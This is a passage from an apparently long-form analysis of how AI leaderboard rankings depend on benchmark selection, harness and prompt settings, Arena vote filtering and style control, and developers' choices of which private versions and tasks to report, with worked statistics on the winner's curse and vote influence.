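Changing the settings can reverse the order of two models even when their scores are further apart. In Parupudi's reference ranking, four pairs of neighbours were 0.1 to 1.3 points apart and reversed in 64% of the configurations on average, while six pairs were 2.2 to 8.2 points apart and reversed in 25%. One of those six, with a gap of 4.8 points, reversed in 12 of the 26 configurations, and only the pair with the widest gap never reversed.

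The likely reason is that a new sample of questions is harder or easier for every model, so most of the change cancels when two models are compared. A new answer format can lower one model's score a lot without changing the score of the model ranked next to it. Testing on more questions wouldn't remove that difference, because it isn't random.

Some prompt changes have a smaller effect. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 models three different prompts for summarising EU legal documents. Some models in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts. Yorke found the same pattern for single prompts. The outcome changed in 43% of reruns when the judge saw no difference between two answers, and in about 5% when it had a strong preference.

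### What a rank correlation hides

Researchers often summarise such experiments with a correlation between the old ranking and the new one. A common choice is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. In Zheng and Yang's experiments, up to 47% of the close pairs reversed even though τ was close to 1, between 0.900 and 0.948.

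First place has very little influence on this number. Suppose the leader among N models falls to place k and all the others keep their order. The leader has swapped with k − 1 models, and there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs in all, so:

τ = 1 − 4(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If the leader among MÖVE's 39 models falls to tenth place and the others keep their order, τ is still 0.976. Among the 4,576 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard, τ is still 0.99998 after the leader falls to hundredth place. A long list of weak models raises the correlation further, because hardly any choice of benchmarks will lift a very weak model above a strong one. Most pairs on such a list keep their order, so changes in the few pairs that readers care about have little effect on τ.

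Real rankings can agree well overall and still differ at the top. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared the published ranks on a leaderboard with ranks from a statistical model that estimates one general ability and filters out noise. The Spearman correlation, which compares each model's place in the two lists, was 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The study doesn't settle which ranking was right at the top, since the statistical model makes its own assumptions. In MÖVE, three of the top ten models dropped out of the top ten for summaries, where the correlation was 0.914, and four dropped out for question answering, where it was 0.877.

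The top score in a ranking also tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, because the luckiest model comes first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by drawing repeated samples of the tasks and ranking the models again. Its corrections to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On a benchmark at the upper end of that range, a two-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is the best.

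The top places can, however, be more stable than those below them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranked models for IT management by weighting each benchmark according to how well it separates models, how many models have taken it and how recent its results are. Under two simpler weightings, the same models stayed in the top three, while models lower in the top ten moved by up to five places. The paper calls the top three positions stable, although first and second place swapped under the simplest weighting. A publisher can't tell in advance whether its leader would stay first under a different method, so it should report how often first place changed and by what margin, alongside any correlation.

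### What the counts mean for the competing views

The cherry-picking studies give the strongest support for fixing the rules in advance. Roque and colleagues' figures apply to an author who sees the results before choosing the datasets, and an author who has to name the datasets first can't search 715 combinations. But Parupudi's results suggest that an evaluator who fixes the format in advance still in effect chooses which model ranks higher, perhaps without knowing it, because letters favor Gemma and digits favor Qwen. Averaging over several formats would avoid this but require more runs.

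BenchHub found that a test built for a particular job sometimes led to a different choice of model. Editors can cite this result to justify revising their indices, but they should also say which job they have in mind.

The evidence on the statistical approach is mixed. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and found that plain averages and item response theory generally ranked them in the same order. This suggests that the choice of statistics may not decide the winner, though seven models are few. Parupudi found a possible weakness in weighting questions by how well they separate strong models from weak ones, as item response models do. The 100 questions that separated the models best were also more sensitive to the harness. On average, 96% of the models got such a question right under some configurations and wrong under others, compared with 85% for all questions.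 When Parupudi cut the test to those 100 questions, an average of 5.7 models could come first, compared with 5.1 for 100 random questions and four for the full set. The difference between 5.7 and 5.1 is small, and Epoch AI weights whole benchmarks instead of questions, so this is a reason to check its index but not yet to distrust it.

Ranking the models on each benchmark and then combining those rankings doesn't protect the final order from these problems. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen combined rankings with MTEB's Borda count, and better prompts still moved a model up two places. A Borda count gives a model the same credit for beating a rival narrowly as for beating it by a wide margin, so one well-chosen phrase in a prompt can reverse the order of two close models on a task.

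A ranking is best supported when its publisher shows how much the order depends on the choice of benchmarks and test settings. The experiments suggest that checks on changes to the questions should focus on models next to each other in the ranking. If the prompt, answer format or scoring changes, publishers also need to check models several points apart.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used a current frontier index. Most tested small or medium-sized open models, often on multiple-choice questions that the leading models of 2026 have largely mastered. The Intelligence Index and similar rankings rely on long tasks, where a model uses tools over many turns and the harness determines what it can remember. The role of the harness could make these rankings more sensitive to settings than multiple-choice tests are, but the lack of answer labels could make them less sensitive.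 GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the effect of settings can be very large, but that is one model on one test.

Part of the missing experiment would take very little work. If Artificial Analysis published every leading model's score on each of its nine benchmarks, anyone could recompute the index for all 511 possible selections of those benchmarks and count how often first place changes. Outsiders currently have to piece the scores together from announcements, and for Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the nine benchmarks still have few or no scores.

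The other part needs new runs. Testing the top five models under two harnesses, twice each to allow for random variation, takes 20 evaluations, or about $174,000 if each costs as much as the evaluation of Opus 5.5. Effort settings would have to stay fixed so that their effect isn't confused with the harness's. The most useful result would be a table of reversals grouped by the size of the original gap (under one point, one to three points, and more than three). If only pairs under one point apart reversed, readers could trust an index's order except between models that close. If pairs three points apart also reversed, the order of most of the top five would be in doubt, because in October 2026 a single point separated the first two models on the Intelligence Index.

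## How few votes can change a leaderboard based on human preferences

Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its votes, so outsiders can recompute its ranking with different selections of votes, though they can't yet recompute the Artificial Analysis index under every selection of benchmarks. In a release of 57,477 Arena votes, researchers changed which model ranked first by removing two votes.

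The site began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and then Arena on 28 January 2026. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site picks the two anonymous models in each comparison, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting.

Voting is voluntary, so the data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes. Arena had passed five million votes by February 2026, but even that many votes reflect only what those people prefer on the questions they happen to ask.

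### Which votes count

Arena discards a good part of the votes before it calculates ratings. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several filters from 2025:

- Deduplication removes about 10% of votes. If a prompt is among the most frequent 0.5%, Arena keeps a limited number of votes on it and drops the rest.
- An AI model flags conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. This removes less than 4% of votes.
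- Arena drops votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because it considers such votes arbitrary.
- It also drops requests for images that visitors sent to text models, and the rare match-ups in which a model faced itself.

Arena also decides which prompts count toward its separate rankings. Its "hard" category includes about a third of all prompts, and its expert ranking includes only 5.5%. In October 2025 it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new rule to past votes.

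In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from its ordinary one-model chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since March, it had turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two random models. The prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimated both effects and corrected the ratings for them.

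In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, although the model had been on those leaderboards since June. The log doesn't include a reason for the recalculation.

Careless votes can shift a ranking too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places. People can also vote dishonestly to push a model up or down, which is a separate problem from deciding which honest votes to count.

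### Correcting for style

Arena can keep a vote and still change what it counts for. In 2024 the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced style control to correct for visitors' preference for long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term starts from this ratio:

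length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The ranking method measures the difference in length between two answers as the difference in their tokens (the chunks of text that models process) divided by their total tokens. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The method estimates how much each style feature helps an answer win at the same time as it estimates the models' ratings. If a model wins partly because its answers are long, the method attributes some of its success to length, and the model's rating falls. Length had about eight times as much effect as any of the formatting features.

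| Model | Rank without style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place until style control moved them to 4th, 11th and 18th respectively. Rankings also depend on which style features are controlled for, and Claude 3 Opus could be 8th, 10th or 14th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first overall with style control, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it on hard prompts. The Decoder reported that in 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from second to fifth with style control on.

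Style control may remove too much. When a model explains its reasoning, its answers are both longer and better, and the length term can't separate the two effects. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials. Arena later found that style had different effects in web search, and in August 2025 it made ratings without style control the default on its web search leaderboard. Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced a similar correction for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

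### Finding the votes that matter most

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Testing every pair among 57,477 votes would mean refitting the ranking model 1.65 billion times, and testing larger sets would take far more.

The researchers used a shortcut instead. They gave every vote a weight of 1 and calculated how fast the rating gap between two models changes as one vote's weight starts to fall. This rate is the vote's influence. For two closely rated models, they removed the votes with the most influence on the gap and refitted all the ratings to check that the order had actually changed. The whole search took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

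The final refit confirms that every reported reversal is real. But the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a smaller set of votes may be enough to reverse a ranking. For the same reason, a failed search doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data moved one preview version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another preview version. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged GPT-4's to be clearly better. The votes may have been mistakes, but a site that discarded every vote an AI judge flagged as odd would no longer be measuring human preferences.

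The table also includes two sports, because the same formula can rank teams and players. The last column uses Arena's ranking by confidence intervals, under which several models can share first place.

| Platform | Who judged | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Removed to change the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
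| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena (images) | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena (web search) | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | – |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

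MT-Bench, which has 80 carefully written questions, was the most stable. The researchers suggest that expert judges and better questions explain this. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because the version of MT-Bench with an AI judge was also fairly stable. Changing its top model took the removal of 40 of 2,400 votes (1.67%). MT-Bench also compares only six models, so its leader probably had fewer close rivals. Rankings can also be fragile without careless voters, since removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games changed the top team.

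Percentages of all votes make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because most votes involve neither of the models that swapped places. Chatbot Arena's data covered 64 models, so the average model took part in about 1,800 votes. After excluding the models in second to fifth place, the researchers had to remove 63 votes to change which model ranked first. That is 0.1% of all votes but about 3.5% of an average model's votes.

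### Why more votes don't always help

A Bradley–Terry fit sets a model's rating so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose a model had a 93% chance of winning a comparison and lost. Removing that vote cuts its expected wins by 0.93 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its rating has to rise. If the other ratings stay fixed, it rises by about:

174 × 0.93 / Σ p(1 − p)

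Here p is the model's chance of winning each comparison, and 174 converts the result to Arena's scale. For a model with 5,000 votes and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, the sum is 1,000, and removing a loss to a weak opponent raises the rating by 0.16 points. Removing a win against the same opponent lowers it by only about 0.01. Surprising losses therefore have the most influence, and removing two of them is enough to overcome a lead of 0.3 points.

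Erasing a five-point lead would take 31 such removals, or 0.6% of the model's votes. With 100 times as many votes, each removal would have a hundredth of the effect, so it would take about 3,100, which is still 0.6%. This assumes that the model has lost that many comparisons of this kind.

The extra votes reduce sampling error, which is how much ratings would vary if a different random set of visitors had voted. The rating's standard error falls from 5.5 points to 0.55, so the five-point lead goes from less than one standard error to about nine. A lead can therefore be far too large to be explained by sampling error and still depend on 0.6% of the votes.

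Removing votes at random changes the rankings much less. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The leader kept first place in 77 of them, and on every other platform it did so in all 100. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also found that random removals barely affected the overall order.

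Those 77 trials also indicate how close the top two models were. Removing a random 1% of votes typically changes a lead by a tenth of its standard error. Since this reversed the order in 23 of 100 trials, the lead must have been smaller than that. The two models were practically tied, and a confidence interval would have shown this without a search for influential votes.

### "Nobody removes those votes"

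One objection is that the two votes were the worst possible pair out of 1.65 billion, and that no publisher picks votes that way. Arena's experience supports this. When it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed, although scores could move more for models with few votes. Deduplication removes thousands of times as many votes as the study did, but it picks them by prompt, not by who won. Style control removes no votes and had a much larger effect, because it shifts many votes in the same direction.

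The reply is weaker for Arena's filter against anomalous voters. If Arena identifies these voters partly by how often they prefer the lower-rated model, the filter removes surprising losses, which are the most influential votes. Arena doesn't explain in the log how it defines an anomaly.

A keynote on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* argued that people use a ranking to predict which model will do best on future tasks, but the votes aren't a perfect random sample of those tasks. If a model leads only because of a few dozen votes, a small difference between Arena's visitors and a company's own staff could put another model ahead for the staff. Confidence intervals don't cover this risk because they assume the sample is random.

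The findings that allow for margins of error are therefore more important than the two-vote result. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 of 10,501 votes meant that the model alone in first place had to share it. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes added another model to the group sharing first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test that required the lower-ranked model to overtake its rival by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many vote changes on average as simply reversing the order, but often still less than 1% of the votes. Most pairs they tested were well below first place.

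All this data is old. The Chatbot Arena votes compare models from 2024 and earlier, and Arena has since changed how it weights match-ups, which widened its margins of error. Nobody has published the same test of Arena's 2026 ratings, although Arena could run it on its full data before each update.

Huang, Shen and colleagues also suggest asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that separate strong models better. Arena's expert ranking takes the second approach, but it uses only 5.5% of the votes, so its margins of error would be about four times as wide. The expert prompts therefore help only if they make the gaps between models at least four times as large.

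## What happens when developers choose which versions and results count

Arena applies its vote filters to every model on the board, but a developer decides, for its own models only, which of several versions to release, which tasks to count and which settings to test with. A developer who chooses after seeing the scores will usually publish a higher score than a repeat of the same test would give.

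### The gain from picking the best of N versions

Suppose a developer enters two versions of a model that are equally good, with a true rating of R. Each measured rating is R plus a random error with a standard error of s, and the two errors are independent. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The errors in the average cancel out over many repeats, so the gain comes from the gap. Its standard deviation is √2·s, and the average size of a normally distributed gap is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. This gives:

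expected gain = ½ · √2·s · √(2/π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56·s

With N versions, the best score stays below some value only if all N scores do. If Φ(x) is the chance that one version's error is less than x standard errors, the chance for all N is Φ(x)^N. The expected gain is the average of that distribution:

expected gain = s · ∫ x · N·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the bell curve. A computer can work out the integral for any N. The table converts the results to rating points for standard errors of 7 and 11 points. A standard error of 7 points is roughly right for an Arena model with 3,000 votes, and 11 points fits a model whose 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either way.

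| Equal versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if s = 7 points | Gain if s = 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 14 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 16 | 25 |

This is the winner's curse again, except that one developer enters all the competitors. If a developer tests 27 versions with 3,000 votes each and reports only the best score, a model that is truly 10 points worse than its rival would appear four points better on average. The gain rises slowly with the number of versions, and going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error. Collecting four times as many votes on each version would halve the gain.

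In practice, the versions' true ratings usually differ too. If those ratings have a standard deviation of t, the expected gain is the same multiple of √(t² + s²). A share of t²/(t² + s²) of that gain is real, and the rest is luck. With 27 versions, s = 7 and t = 10, the winner scores about 24 points above the average version. About 16 of those points are a real improvement, and the other eight would disappear in a new test.

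### Meta's 27 private versions

In the spring of 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Arena of letting a few companies benefit from this effect. The researchers came from Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and from several universities and institutes. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Their data covered two million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025.

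Arena did not disclose who was testing unreleased models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Adding Arena's leaderboard for images raised Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and they may not be typical because the period included a major Meta launch.

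As a test, the researchers also entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the two copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct, since the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 15 points. But a developer can gain from noise alone by picking the higher-scoring copy. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is more than twice its standard error, so some of it was probably real.

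The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which by the formula above implies that the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily. In its own simulation, based on real Arena votes, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. The table's estimate for the same case is 16 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible, and luck alone can't explain the paper's 50-point gain at that number of votes.

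Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes the simulation for mixing luck with real differences between versions, and argues that a benchmark is meant to identify the better version. The distinction is fair, but 11 points is not negligible when the leading models are a few points apart.

LMArena also argued that the bias soon goes to zero because visitors keep casting new votes. How soon depends on what happens to the old ones. Until 2025, Arena counted votes from the start of testing toward the 2,000 that a model needed before its score appeared. If a model has 3,000 lucky early votes with a bias of 11 points and then gets 2,000 fresh ones, the combined bias is:

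11 × 3,000 / 5,000 = 6.6 points

Reducing the bias to two points would take 13,500 new votes. If Arena discarded the early votes, the bias would disappear immediately, but the margin of error would be wider for a while.

### Votes, prompts and removed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers received 29.7% combined. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all comparisons on its busiest day, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka.

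LMArena replied that the best models appear more often because visitors prefer using them, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from definitions, since the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to almost 39%.

Arena adjusts for how often each pair of models appears, so unequal shares don't necessarily distort the ratings. The larger concern is that companies learn what visitors ask. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends there, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only a fifth of its data. Some prompts also repeat, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 reached it again word for word in January.

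To measure how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
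| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% gain often quoted from the paper. The exam scores fell slightly, so the copies had improved on Arena-style questions but not in general knowledge. If Arena's visitors voted as the judge did, the increase in win rate would equal about 200 rating points.

LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. This is a sound objection, and a model already trained on a lot of chat data would gain less than this small one did. Still, the experiment shows that training on Arena's data can raise a model's score without making the model better at other things.

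Arena also removed models without announcing it. Its code listed 47 of the 243 public models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and between 87% and 89% of open ones, a smaller difference than the paper's complaint suggests.

Removing a model can change the order of those that remain. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When D stayed for all 2,000 comparisons, B lost to it in many of the later ones. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins but avoided the later losses to D, so it ranked too high. The simulated models had unusually lopsided strengths, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how large it was on Arena.

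### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

Meta's launch post for Llama 4, quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, but Meta released a different version to the public. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that the score differences between many models were small.

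LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, which gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to please voters. A fall of 30 places is hard to explain by luck, so the experimental version was probably better at winning votes. This fits LMArena's argument that big gains come from real differences between versions. But people who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a model without that advantage.

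Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score can then be genuine even though no single model achieved them all.

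### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having an unstated policy, noting that LMSYS (2024) had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules allowed private tests and withdrawals. But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions at once, which suggests that the old rules hadn't made this clear.

In May 2025 LMArena added that sentence. It also began to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September it dropped the threshold of ten. It now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in, but doesn't say how many are enough.

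Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, covers part of what *The Leaderboard Illusion* asked for:

| Recommendation in the paper | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private version | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, as far as Arena's system can handle them |
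| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show pairs according to how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Public list of models retired from comparisons |

To prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, Arena requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. In April 2026, Arena also let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but its current policy no longer mentions this option.

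In May 2025 Arena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July on, but its current policy mentions only sharing portions. Outsiders can't calculate how much a developer gained from choosing among private versions unless Arena publishes the number of those versions and their scores.

### Twenty-three missing tasks

Developers have even more freedom with results that they measure and publish themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, which announced a rival model that month, reported 74.5%. But Anthropic tested its model on all 500 tasks, while OpenAI left out 23 that did not run reliably on its computers.

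GPT-5's score of 74.9% on the remaining 477 tasks means it solved about 357. If the 23 omitted tasks count as failures, its score on all 500 is 71.4%, three points behind Claude Opus 4.1, and if it would have solved them all, its score is 76%. It needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead. At its success rate on the other tasks, it would have solved about 17 and narrowly kept its lead.

Counting every omitted task as a failure is therefore too harsh. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the organization leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. Removing them from another tester's results for GPT-5 mini lowered its score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run. Anthropic had used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it fixed the problem.

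The scores of 74.9% and 74.5% should be treated as a tie, whichever tasks are counted. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 75%, each score has a standard error of about two points. OpenAI published the names of the 23 tasks it left out, so anyone with task-by-task results for Claude Opus 4.1 could compare the two models on the same 477. It also disclosed giving GPT-5 a short prompt stressing careful checking, which had not helped its older model o3.

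Omitting tasks matters more once a benchmark is nearly solved. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking with 97%, failing 15 of 500 tasks. Leaving out 23 tasks that included those 15 would have raised its score to 100%. The top three models were less than one point apart. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### Effort, harness and a second model

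A developer or tester can also change a score without leaving anything out, by choosing the model's effort setting. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, one point behind Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. The effort setting mattered more with version 5's benchmarks than with version 4.3's. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20.

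Ranking every model at its maximum setting compares their ability, but the ranking is different for a buyer who can spend a dollar per task. That buyer can run Opus 5.5 at low effort for $0.98 or GPT-6.1 Terra at maximum effort for $0.96. At maximum effort, Terra is among the ten highest-scoring models in the firm's comparison.

OpenAI and ARC Prize argued publicly in 2026 over the harness for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test in which models explore unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long record. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that this handicapped a model trained to keep its reasoning and summarize long conversations, as it does in ChatGPT.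 ARC Prize answered that using the same setup for every company keeps the comparison fair.

ARC Prize has since published both kinds of result. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the adapted harness than with the standard one, and the run cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's launch post for the model gives the adapted score, 99.9%, in its opening summary.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% with the standard setup. Astra is therefore almost nine points behind Fable if both use the standard setup, and 21 points ahead if its adapted result counts instead. Neither comparison shows which model is better, because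 the standard setup may suit one company's models more than another's, and the second comparison gives only Astra an adapted setup.

Some leaderboard entries combine two models. The second, called a fallback, takes over some requests, for instance when the first declines to answer. In June 2026 the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to such entries. Artificial Analysis labels one of its Opus 5.5 entries "max with fallback".

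If the first model hands over 5% of the tasks and the second solves 60% of those, the entry scores three points higher than if the handed-over tasks counted as failures. In October 2026, that was three times the gap between the top two models on the Intelligence Index. The combined score is useful to customers who get the same fallback when they buy the service, but it's misleading as a measure of the first model's ability. A tester could serve both purposes by also publishing the share of tasks that the second model handled and the score without them.

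### When the best result is the right one

There is a good case for using best results. A model may fail a task because of a bad prompt, too little time or a harness that erased its notes, so one failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task. A success is much stronger evidence that it can, provided it didn't have the answer in advance. Measuring the upper limit of a model's ability therefore requires finding the setup in which it performs best, which is why Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark. Arena defends private testing on similar grounds, arguing that developers and users both benefit if the best version is released.

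The argument works better for single tasks than for average scores. An average can be high by luck, and the more settings a tester tries, the more luck inflates the highest average. Suppose five effort settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.4 points, as can happen on Terminal-Bench-Science. The highest of the five scores will be about four points too high on average, while the score of a model with only one setting won't be inflated this way.

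A tester can remove this bonus by choosing the setting with one set of runs and measuring the score with a new set. The developer's model still gets its best setup, but the lucky runs no longer count. This requires one extra evaluation per model. It would work equally well for Arena, which could choose the version on early votes and rate it only on later ones. Arena has already restarted the count in this way for Claude Fable 5.

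If new runs are too expensive, readers can still estimate how much of a score is luck from the number of versions the developer tested. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote beside the top model listing that number and the scores of the unreleased versions. For a model chosen from 27 versions with a standard error of seven points, up to 14 points of its rating may be luck. The unreleased scores would help narrow this down. If the versions' scores are spread much more widely than their standard errors, the versions must differ in quality, and less of the winner's lead is luck.

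## Two cases from 2026 in which the choice of components decided the order

A developer that publishes only its best version raises one model's score, but every entrant's score can change at once when a publisher changes the components of an index or a government decides how many points the index is worth. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, the day after it scored OpenAI's new flagship model. Two and a half weeks earlier, South Korea's science ministry had eliminated from a national competition the entrant with the highest score on the same index.

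### GPT-6 Astra's first five days

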